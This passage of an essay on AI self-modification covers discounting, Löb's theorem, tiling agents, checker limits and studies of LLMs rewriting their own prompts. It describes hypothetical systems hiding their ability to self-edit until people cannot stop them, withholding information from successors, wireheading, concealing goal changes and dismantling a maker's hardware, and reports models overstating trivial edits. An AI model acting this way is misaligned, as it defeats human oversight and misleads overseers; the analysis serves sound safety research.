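where m is the number of days since the edit. If the agent makes the edit on day 0, then on day 10 its successor values the $100 at 100/11 and the $110 at 110/12, so it waits for the larger sum. If the agent makes the same edit on day 2, its successor values them on day 10 at 100/9 and 110/10, and takes the $100.

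The edit therefore locks in whatever the agent preferred that day. Both successors are consistent over time, so a later consistency test would not reveal that the same system could have become either one. Whoever decides when the agent may edit itself also decides which successor it becomes, perhaps without knowing it. The timing of the edit also affects other choices. On day 10, the successor from day 0 values a dollar tomorrow at 11/12 of a dollar today, while one created that morning values it at only half.

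An agent avoids the problem if it discounts a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay. If that proportion is 5%, $110 a day later is always worth $104.50 by comparison, so the agent always prefers to wait. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz that no other rule based only on the length of the delay is consistent. Miller and Yampolskiy conclude that a system whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent over time, and that a system that copied human preferences could be too.

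They also give reasons why such a system might not make the edit. Its creators may have blocked changes to its utility function, or it may have other ways to control its later self, such as making it less intelligent or withholding information from it so that it would trust the old plan more than its own judgment. The system might also hide its ability to edit itself until people could no longer stop it. These responses seem more dangerous than the original inconsistency because they would make the system less able to notice mistakes or harder for people to supervise.

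Inconsistency over time can also stop a system from ever acting. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward only once. The reward grows while the agent waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. The agent considers only the present step and the next one, so it always prefers to wait for the larger reward, and it never collects anything. Similarly, a system would never repair a known fault if it always preferred to do so the next day.

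This outcome depends on the situation as well as the discount rule. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) reports a simulation of an agent that valued a reward x, delayed by D, at x / (1 + κD), where a higher κ means less patience. The agent procrastinated forever when κ was 1.8 but acted consistently at every other setting tested. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent with a very nearly consistent discount rule loses little value by its original standards, so rounding errors in a consistent rule should not cause this kind of failure.

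### What follows from a contradiction

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a system accepts both "The hall has a kitchen" and "The hall has no kitchen". From the first, it can infer "Either the hall has a kitchen or deleting the safety checks is harmless", because an "or" statement is true if either part is true. The second belief rules out the kitchen, which leaves "Deleting the safety checks is harmless".

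Contradictory axioms would be a serious problem for a system that relies on proofs to approve its own changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. If its axioms contradict one another, there is a proof that any given rewrite is beneficial and another that it is harmful, so requiring a proof gives no protection.

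The machine would still have to find a proof that relies on the contradiction. If the contradiction were well hidden, the machine could search for years and find only sound proofs. The danger would be greater if it looked for the rewrite with the largest provable benefit, because it could use the contradiction to "prove" a larger benefit than any real improvement offers.

Language models do not usually reason this way. If a model contradicts itself about the kitchen, it need not accept every logical consequence of its two statements, and it is unlikely to conclude anything about safety checks. Logicians have also designed paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

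They can still make it accept too much. As with "always recommend the hall", the party assistant's verdict on an edit can depend on which question it starts from. Suppose a harmful edit looks good under 10% of possible wordings, and the assistant tries 20 wordings and makes the edit if it looks good under any of them. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that it makes the edit is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

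If the assistant required an edit to look good under all 20 wordings, a useful edit that looks good under 90% of wordings would pass only 12% of the time. A majority vote would almost always give the right answer for both edits. Voting works less well if the verdicts are not independent, for example because most wordings share a misleading phrase.

The original logical problem returns if a language model uses a proof checker to approve changes to its code. The checker confirms that the code has some property, given a list of assumptions. If one assumption states that a log file is always empty and another that it always contains an entry, the checker will accept a proof that the code has any property at all. This can happen even if the model doesn't reason formally. Engineers can check for conflicting assumptions by trying to prove something absurd, such as 0 = 1, but the assumptions may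 still conflict even if they don't find a proof.

### Small errors with distant costs

A system with coherent goals and beliefs can still make imperfect choices. To see why this matters, we can start with an agent that chooses perfectly.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent chooses an action at each step, along with the policy it will use to choose its next action. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and multiplies later utility by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. If γ is 0.9, its total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

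Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a command that would change its utility function to one that always returns 1. What it does depends on how it judges the future:

- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then. It uses the command, and no longer needs to win at chess.
- An "ignorant" agent predicts its future moves as if no edit could change them. It is indifferent to the command and might use it by accident.
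- A "realistic" agent predicts how the edit would change its play and judges the result by its current utility function. It sees that its successor would win fewer games, so it doesn't use the command.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. This is because choosing a worse successor would itself be suboptimal. The agent can still make harmless edits, such as ones that let it calculate faster. The theorem does not help if the original utility function is bad, which is one of several obstacles that remain even for coherent agents.

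In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) allow the agent to be imperfect in four ways. It may have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor, or it may sometimes choose a slightly suboptimal option.

With any of the first three faults, the agent still chooses what is best according to its own goals and beliefs. It never picks a successor that it expects to do worse, so its losses do not grow over time. For example, if its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step and γ is 0.9, it loses at most

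2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2

out of a possible 10. This limit is the same at the first step and at the thousandth.

Imperfect choice is different. Suppose the agent's first choice, including its choice of successor, can cost it up to ε in expected discounted utility. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1. The agent may therefore accept a successor that will lose as much as

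ε / γᵗ⁻¹

from step t onwards, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). This limit grows exponentially with t. If ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, it grows as follows:

| Step | Largest possible loss from that step on | Share of the maximum utility of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 12 | 0.32 | 3% |
| 23 | 1.02 | 10% |
| 34 | 3.24 | 32% |
| 45 | 10 | 100% |

For example, the agent could choose a successor that works perfectly for 44 steps and achieves nothing after that. Measured at step 1, the loss is only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.097, which is within the agent's margin of error. Rare failures can also fit within the margin. If a successor fails completely in a situation with a 1% chance of occurring, the expected loss is at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

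The agent's choices can be incoherent even though its utility function ranks the options consistently. If it ignores utility differences smaller than 0.1, it may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A when all three have nearly equal utility. Tětek and colleagues assume time-consistent discounting, so this incoherence doesn't depend on the agent's preferences changing over time.

However, the damage depends on discounting. If the agent counted every step in a fixed period equally, a late loss would count in full at the start, and no successor it accepted could lose more than 0.1. The exponential growth is also harmless by the agent's own standards, which give the distant future almost no weight. It becomes a problem if developers care about what happens at step 45 and added discounting only to simplify the calculations.

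Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst case, so an agent may do better than this. They also assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody corrects it. If people confirmed every 11 steps that the system's choices were within 0.1 of the best available, the limit would reset to 0.1 each time and never rise above about 0.32. This would require a reliable way to test each successor.

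### Testing an unpredictable system

People can test a successor in only a small sample of the situations it may face, so they must infer from those tests how it will behave in others. If its choice in one situation gives no indication of its choice in a related one, nobody can rely on it, even if every choice they have seen was reasonable. This is why Ajayi and colleagues consider coherent values necessary for trust.

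Suppose a caterer offers the family's assistant a $50 discount in return for the guests' addresses, and the assistant refuses. If it has coherent preferences and values a larger discount more, it will also refuse $40 or $30, so one test covers every smaller offer. But if it has the kind of incoherence that Ajayi and colleagues found in language models, it might refuse $50 and accept $40, so a tester would have to try each amount separately. Ajayi and colleagues' experiment took about 420,000 questions per model to cover 100 ladders of outcomes, and testers would have to repeat them all for each successor.

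Incoherence also makes changes harder to detect. If an assistant has always recommended the hall, a single recommendation of the garden shows that something has changed. But if an assistant recommends the garden for half of all wordings of the question and its successor does so for 60%, testers would need nearly 400 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

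However, a system can be predictable without being coherent. If the party assistant always makes the same mistake about the weather, the family can learn to allow for it. So the argument from unpredictability supports requiring behaviour that carries over from one case to the next. Coherence helps achieve this, but it isn't the only way.

One of Ajayi and colleagues' checks measures predictability more directly, by fitting a model's preferences to 80% of its choices and testing how well they predict the other 20%. Testers could similarly fit preferences to some of the original system's choices, then use them to predict both its other choices and its successor's. If the predictions were accurate for the original but not for the successor, the successor's preferences had probably changed. If they were inaccurate for both, the original had no stable preferences to preserve, at least among the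 choices tested.

When an incoherent system tests its own successor, its inconsistencies also affect the test. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the scores used to accept updates rose while external measures of correctness fell. They add that if a system can also revise its evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in those criteria instead of better performance.

### Models that rewrite their own prompts

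In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six language models rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could write drafts, test a draft by talking to a copy of itself that used it, and then adopt the draft or declare that no further change was needed. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

Each run used one of three kinds of instruction, which gave the model no goal, the goal of making itself happier, or the goal of making itself better. Each model had three runs with each kind, for a total of 54 runs.

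For the runs that asked for a better version, Stroganov also checked whether the changes were improvements. The model answered one of its own test questions twice, once with the older prompt and once with the newer one. The same model, using the older prompt, then judged the two answers without being told which prompt had produced which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

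| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop (out of 9) | Drafts it rejected | Newer version better | Older version better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% | Not judged | Not judged | Not judged |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

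Whether a model stopped depended more on the model than on the instruction, although the instruction mattered too. Models stopped in 15 of the 18 runs without a goal, but in only 7 of the 18 in which they were asked for a better version. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still did not stop. GPT-4o once described a "remarkable evolution" after it had mostly swapped adjectives, such as "Unbounded" for "Enhanced". Grok-4 called a change "a genuine step forward" when it had only added the words "health literacy" to a list.

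When GPT-4o judged the 20 of its own changes that Stroganov sampled, it found no gain in any of them. The changes may still have had an effect, because GPT-4o's verdict depended on the order of the answers in every comparison, as it would if the model always favoured the answer in a particular position. Stroganov acknowledges that the test measures whether a model can detect a difference between its own answers, not whether one is better. But this dependence on order also makes GPT-4o a poor judge of its own edits, because it has little basis for deciding which version to keep.

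GPT-5.1 did worse than if it had made no changes, since the judge preferred the older version more than twice as often as the newer one. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge tended to prefer the more concise answers that the older prompts produced. This resembles the imperfect choice that Tětek and colleagues analyse, because the model accepted successors that were worse by its own standards. But it isn't evidence of exponential damage, because the test compared neighbouring versions and did not measure the total loss over a run.

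Claude Opus 4.5 had the best results, but its gains, like Sonnet 4.5's, came mostly from its first prompts. The two models made only six later changes in these runs, and the comparisons for those changes split evenly among better, worse and no clear difference. No model considered whether an apparent improvement might be due to chance. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes and decisions and found none that questioned a test's reliability because a model's answers vary from run to run.

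In one run, Gemini-3 Pro appeared to have a circular preference among possible selves. While trying to make itself happier, it adopted a series of named characters and criticized each before replacing it. The Gardener replaced the Weaver because a tapestry "does not grow", the Resonator replaced the Gardener, and the Prism replaced the Resonator. The Weaver returned two versions after one of the Prism's appearances. The model was working to return to something like an earlier version, much as the taxi passenger spends money to return to Berkeley. However, a wish for novelty could produce the same sequence, and Stroganov did not ask the model to choose directly between the characters.

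The values in the prompts were fairly stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most of every model's runs, usually from the first version. A search of the 134 prompts that models wrote without a goal found no language about seeking power or deceiving or manipulating people. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped earlier wording about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Sonnet 4.5 reduced one prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

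A prompt's wording is weak evidence of how a model behaves. The eight-word prompt does not mention helpfulness, but the model using it may have been as helpful as before, because its weights had not changed. A model can also keep the word "honesty" in its prompt and become less honest. The unchanged weights probably helped to keep the stated values stable too. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values outside the experiment, the values in each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. A system that retrained itself would lose this source of stability. With only three runs for each combination of model and instruction, the differences between models are uncertain.

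### Measuring drift from the first answer

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (*SAHOO*, 2026) tried to measure whether a system drifts away from its original goals as it improves. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. The model answered each task, received feedback and tried again for up to 20 rounds. Sahoo and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but only the prompts changed, and the model's weights stayed the same.

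Their Goal Drift Index compares each later answer with the first one. It combines four measures, mostly on a scale from 0 to 1:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

"Distribution" here means how far recent answers as a group have moved from the original ones. Sahoo and colleagues used a small set of trial tasks to set the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44. Average drift was 0.320 for programming, 0.330 for mathematics and 0.354 for truthful answers. Quality rose by 18.3%, 16.8% and 3.8%, respectively. Drift stayed level or fell over time in 121 tasks and rose in 68.

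These averages do not show that the model's goals were safe. The rules stopped a task when its drift passed the threshold, which helped keep the averages below it. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same tasks without the safeguards, so the safeguards' effect is unknown. They also report incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks in which the answers settled.

The index also does not measure coherence or good values. Correcting a wrong first answer counts as drift, while changing "do not share the guests' addresses" to "do share the guests' addresses" may barely raise the index, because the structure and most of the vocabulary stay the same. The separate checks for rule violations were more informative. They found no violations in programming or mathematics but 170 in the truthfulness tasks, including 91 cases of fabrication.

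### Coherence before and after

Neither Stroganov nor Sahoo and colleagues measured probabilistic or preference coherence before and after the changes, so their results can't show whether less coherent systems produce worse successors, or whether self-modification makes a system more or less coherent. The studies of stock forecasts and preference ladders did measure coherence, but in models that were not modifying themselves. Pu and colleagues find that evaluations of systems that revise their own methods of improvement focus more on gains in capability than on whether the systems still stay within their constraints and people can still intervene.

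A direct test would take systems with similar abilities but different levels of coherence and let each modify itself under the same rules. Researchers would ask every version the same linked questions about probabilities and preferences, and an independent judge would check whether each successor still respected the original limits. Stroganov released the records of all 54 runs, so researchers could start by asking these questions of models that use the earlier and later prompts.

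## Can a coherent system trust the successor it builds?

Even a coherent system can make a mistake when it builds a successor. If the successor then builds another, and so on, small risks add up. Suppose each change keeps the system's original goal with probability 0.999, and failures are independent. The chance that the goal survives a thousand changes is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

For the goal to survive with probability 0.99, each change would have to preserve it with probability 0.99999. Testing can hardly establish a probability that high. Even if the tests were a fair sample of what the successor would face, it would have to pass about 300,000 in a row before testers could be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100,000 cases. A mathematical proof can cover every case, so early research on this problem studied agents that rely on proofs.

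### An agent that acts only on proof

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described "tiling agents", which approve successors that work the same way they do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) explains that a set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties is not motivated to change them, so the properties repeat over time like tiles on a floor.

Suppose the party assistant acts only after it has proved that the action is safe, which here means that it won't reveal the guests' addresses. It is considering a faster successor that would follow the same rule and use the same formal system, T, for its proofs. The assistant can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it argues in general terms:

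1. The successor will act only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore, everything the successor does will be safe.

The difficulty is in step 2. The assistant does its own reasoning in T, so it would have to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 what this would imply. Löb's theorem applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and to any statement P:

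If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. If T could prove that conditional for every statement P, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1 and "deleting the safety checks is harmless".

The proof uses a statement S that refers to itself: "If T proves S, then P." Logicians have a standard method for constructing such statements. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". The argument then runs as follows:

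1. If T proves S, it also proves that it proves S, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. Combining this with S itself, T proves P.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
3. By assumption, T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Putting the two together, it proves "if T proves S, then P".
4. That statement is S, so T has proved S.
5. By step 1, T proves P.

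The argument holds whatever P is about. The result is that an agent can't consistently base its trust in its later self on a general trust in its own proofs. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

The same problem affects some models of agents that do not use formal proofs. The argument assumes only that an agent knows whatever it can prove, draws conclusions from what it knows, and knows that it knows these things. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for this reason once an agent can form statements about itself. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction.

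### Partial solutions

One solution is to let each agent trust only a weaker formal system than its own. Suppose T₀ is ordinary arithmetic, T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉ without running into Löb's theorem. But each successor can prove slightly less than its maker, even though it is supposed to be an improvement, and the tenth, which reasons in T₀, cannot approve another successor this way.

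An endless descending sequence of systems would never run out, but it creates another problem. Suppose an agent must make sure a button eventually gets pressed, but may leave the job to its successor if it can prove that the button will get pressed. The successor follows the same rule, so the agent concludes that the successor will either press the button or correctly prove that a later agent will. Every agent in the chain can reason this way, and then none of them ever presses it. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

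Löb's theorem can also help an agent. If an agent can show that a proof of "continuing is safe" would make continuing safe, the theorem implies that such a proof exists. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* applies this argument to a chain of agents that can quit, continue or explode, and finds that success depends on the order in which they consider their options. If an agent has to consider exploding before it has correctly worked out the result of continuing, it can't trust itself. The post concludes that the argument is not a robust basis for trust.

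The assistant could also give up on general trust and prove something specific about its successor's code, such as that it never sends the address list over the internet. Engineers routinely prove facts like this about particular programs, and Löb's theorem does not prevent such proofs. But someone has to decide in advance which facts matter, and the successor can use only methods that its maker can verify.

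### Trusting without predicting

An agent can't predict every action of a more intelligent successor, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent as the successor. It therefore has to judge the successor in more abstract terms, much as a beginner who lets a chess grandmaster play for her expects to win without knowing the moves. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarizes their report on it in *New report* (2015).

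Standard expected utility theory obscures the problem by assuming logical omniscience. As *Embedded Agency* points out, an omniscient agent that knows its later self will act optimally can also work out exactly what that later self will do. An agent with limited computing power may know that its later self will act optimally without being able to calculate what it will do. Fallenstein and Soares studied proofs because they considered them the best available model of such abstract reasoning, but thought real agents were unlikely to rely on proofs alone.

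Real agents would probably settle for high credences. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But credences about one's own credences can still cause paradoxes. For example, let X be the statement "My credence in X is below 0.5", which works like the earlier statement about its own market price. A system that knows its exact credence in X always has a reason to change that credence.

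In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out, which they presented in a paper that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced. They required only that a system know its credences to within any margin, however small:

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

A credence of exactly 0.5 in X satisfies this rule. The system is certain that its credence is between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower range around 0.5, but is unsure whether it is below 0.5. The four researchers proved that some coherent set of credences follows the rule for every statement. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, their proof doesn't show how to compute these credences.

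A rule slightly stronger than the 2013 one can bring the contradictions back. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the rule that an agent certain of something is also certain that it is certain. Adding this rule to a minimal set of axioms about an agent's own probabilities produces a contradiction. Under the 2013 rule, an agent that is certain of A can be sure that its credence in A is above 0.999, but need not be sure that the credence is exactly 1.

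A more serious problem for trust is that a coherent system that follows the 2013 rule must give credence 0 to the general claim that its credences are coherent and follow this rule, as *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves. If the system built an exact copy of itself, it would also have to give credence 0 to the same claim about the copy, even though the claim would be true.

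### What logical inductors expect of themselves

Logical inductors, the reasoners whose credences are market prices, can trust their later beliefs in a weaker sense. A coherent forecaster's credence today equals the average of the credences it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. In the earlier example of clouds at breakfast, the assistant expected to move to 0.9 if it saw clouds and 0.3 if it did not, each with a probability of 0.5, and

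0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6,

its credence the evening before. In the long run, a logical inductor comes to satisfy a similar condition for changes that come from further thinking. If it gives 0.6 to an unproved theorem, its later credences should also average about 0.6 by its own estimate.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of self-trust for logical inductors. Roughly, if a logical inductor learned that its later credence in a statement would be above 0.95, it would raise its current credence to at least about 0.95 if it wasn't there already. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contrasts this with trust in one's own proofs, which Löb's theorem rules out. It argues that reasoners should still trust their own thinking fairly well most of the time, as people seem to do.

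Statements like X are an exception. If the inductor learned that its later credence in X would be exactly 0.49, it would conclude that X was true and reject that credence. This seems harmless, because the exact number is itself evidence about X.

These theorems apply in the long run, and only to the later beliefs of the same reasoner. An assistant that knows its successor will forecast the weather well can't conclude from this that the successor will keep the guests' addresses private. The successor might also reason differently, so trust between different reasoners is a separate question. Demski's 2026 research project, described in MATS's *Abram Demski*, is about when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress by AI.

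### An agent with no reason to edit itself

*Understanding Trust* studies decisions as well as beliefs. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have committed to before it learned what situation it was in.

Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that decides only once it sees heads will refuse, because paying brings it nothing. But before the flip, a commitment to pay has an expected value of

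0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

An ordinary agent that foresaw this game would want to edit itself so that it would pay, but an updateless agent doesn't need the edit because it pays anyway.

In the simplest form of updateless decision theory, an agent uses a single calculation to choose a policy that specifies what to do in every possible situation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification, because some policy without the edit produces the same behaviour and is therefore equally good. The proof assumes that only behaviour affects the outcome, so nothing rewards or punishes the agent for how it thinks. The result has little bearing on trust, because the agent settles everything in the first calculation and has no later decisions to trust.

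In another version, the agent makes a separate choice in each situation it meets. This is more realistic, but the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chose red the first time, the expected value of red is 0.8 × $5 = $4 and that of green is 0.2 × $10 = $2. This kind of reasoning can lead the agent to press red both times and get $5 when it could have had $10. It would therefore have a reason to edit itself to press green.

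The main theorem of *Understanding Trust* covers this version under five assumptions. Suppose that on Monday the assistant can edit itself so that it will book the hall on Friday. The assumptions are:

- **Limited self-modification:** Each edit fixes a single action in one other situation, and that action is not itself an edit.
- **Fine-grained fairness:** Making the edit is exactly as good as pretending to make it on Monday and then booking the hall on Friday anyway.
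- **Faith in joint argmax:** The assistant expects the instruction "on Friday, do whatever belongs to the best combination of Monday and Friday actions" to work at least as well as naming the best combination outright.
- **Action coordination:** The assistant is certain that the best Friday action considered by itself also belongs to the best combination.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure:** The assistant is certain that it will choose the action with the highest expected utility on Friday, but it may not know which action that is.

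By fairness, the edit is worth the same as pretending on Monday and booking the hall on Friday, which can't be worth more than the best combination of a Monday action without an edit and a Friday action. By faith in joint argmax, the assistant does at least as well if it leaves Friday to "whatever belongs to the best combination". By action coordination, that is the best Friday action considered by itself, which the assistant knows it will choose without any edit. It therefore has no reason to prefer the edit.

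*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes the theorem as applying to an agent with a coherent prior and logical omniscience. The proof uses the agent's probability distribution throughout, but logical omniscience is not one of the five assumptions. The closest is faith in joint argmax, which requires the assistant to know how good its Friday choice will be before working out what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They admit that this assumption almost defeats the purpose of reasoning about a successor one can't predict.

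The other assumptions also exclude many realistic cases. Retraining a model changes its behaviour in many situations at once, while the theorem allows an edit to change only one. Fairness fails whenever people care about how a system works. For example, if the family would use only an assistant whose reasoning it could inspect, two assistants that behave identically could get different results. *In defense of open-minded UDT* nevertheless argues that tiling results need an assumption like fairness, since an environment could otherwise penalize agents for keeping their way of thinking.

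Even if all the assumptions hold, the agent may be indifferent to an edit and make it anyway. The theorem also applies to any utility function, so under it an agent with harmful goals has no more reason to change than one with good goals. Everitt and colleagues' result about agents that start with an optimal policy has the same limitation.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens the assumption of faith in joint argmax by letting the agent's estimate fall short by some amount ε. The same proof then shows that an edit can seem better than the best alternative by at most ε, so the theorem remains useful when the assumption is slightly wrong. The paper also argues that, under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. However, the limit applies only to individual edits, and Tětek and colleagues found that losses can grow over a chain of edits when an agent accepts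 a small shortfall every time it chooses a successor.

### Can a test approve every real improvement?

In practice, a separate program often decides whether to accept a change, for example by running tests or asking another model for a review. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if such a program must always reach a decision, and the programs it judges may run for any length of time, it cannot approve every real improvement and reject every other change.

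Suppose the present system fails at some task, and any new version that succeeds counts as a real improvement. By a standard theorem of computer science, a program can contain its own description. One can therefore write a new version that runs the checker on itself, then fails at the task if the checker approves it and succeeds if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

Asking the checker to pick just one improvement from a list of proposals doesn't help either, because whoever writes the list can include a program that defeats the checker. A checker that makes random choices and is wrong at most a third of the time is also impossible, because an ordinary program could try all the random choices and give the more likely verdict. Keeping the checker's code secret makes it harder to write the program that defeats it, but that program still exists.

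Moser and colleagues describe several weaker checks that remain possible:

- A checker can approve only changes that come with a proof of improvement. If its proof system is reliable, it never approves a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. The Gödel machine works this way.
- A checker can run each of a limited number of candidates for a limited time. If any of them improves on the present system within that time, it will find one. The program that does the opposite of the verdict no longer works, because it would run out of time before the checker had finished.
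- A checker can consult a person. The theorem covers only fully automatic procedures, so it does not rule this out, although it also gives no reason to think that people would judge correctly.

A time limit introduces a different risk. Suppose a system can solve ten tasks, but all of them too slowly to pass a timed test. Each change makes it fast at one more task and unable to do another:

| Changes so far | Solved in time (test score) | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Total solved |
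|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Every change passes the test because the score rises each time, yet the system ends up able to do only half of what it could at first. This can happen without anyone tricking the checker. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

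This is probably more relevant in practice than the impossibility theorem, which is close to a result that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that a good checker will often be wrong about ordinary changes. It is more worrying when the system proposing changes can predict the checker's judgments, because the system may then learn to satisfy the checker without improving.

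### Does the problem need separate work?

Christiano, who helped develop the 2013 rule for credences, doubts that stable self-improvement is an especially important safety problem. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an AI that shares our values and estimates quantities as well as we do. The value of building a particular successor is just another quantity to estimate, so the AI would weigh the risks of building it as well as we would, without a special theory of self-trust. It could also take over any remaining research on the problem.

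He also doubts that a system would go through a very long chain of changes. Ten improvements of 30% multiply its efficiency by 1.3¹⁰ ≈ 13.8, which he thinks would make the earlier work on its design obsolete. He therefore suggests planning for "tens" of changes instead of "billions". If each change preserves the goal with a probability of 0.999, the goal survives ten changes with a probability of 0.99.

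Combining small changes into larger ones does not by itself reduce the risk. If a thousand small changes are grouped into ten batches of a hundred, and each small change still fails independently, each batch keeps the goal with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905, and all ten keep it with a probability of 0.37, as before. Christiano responds that related failures tend to occur together, and that the old system can watch the new one at work and check its results. He worries most about mistakes that change a system's goal but leave its behavior almost exactly as intended, giving it a reason to hide the change. He expects these to be much rarer than ordinary bugs.

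An AI that starts out rejecting some valid form of reasoning might design successors that reject it too. But Christiano expects an effective reasoner to adopt whatever forms of reasoning lead to correct predictions. He adds that people trust themselves because of experience, not an axiom.

His argument is persuasive as a reply to Löb's theorem, since nobody needs a proof of their own reliability before making plans. But it assumes that the AI already shares our values and makes well-calibrated estimates. These assumptions are the main difficulty for a system that assigns a probability of 0.6 to both rain and dry weather, or that has goals its makers did not intend.

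### Would a system refuse to build a successor?

If a system can't ensure that its successor will share its goals, it might prefer not to build one. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable AI threatens its less capable maker for the same reasons that it threatens people. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI starts dismantling the hardware that the first one runs on.

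Copying the goal exactly may not prevent this. If the first AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes, its copy will get credit only for its own paper clips, and the two will compete for resources. The first AI could instead give both a single shared goal, but Salib argues that AIs trying to align more capable AIs would still face mostly the same difficulties as people do.

Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognizing the danger, and aligning an improved system. An AI that can improve itself may do so if it doesn't recognize the danger, but it has a reason to stop if it recognizes the danger and can't align a successor. Salib expects roughly human-level intelligence to be enough to recognize the danger but not to solve alignment, and so predicts that progress will level off around there for a time, at least if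 the choice is left to AIs. Competition could still push reluctant AIs into improving themselves, but Salib argues that they may be better than people at cooperating to prevent this.

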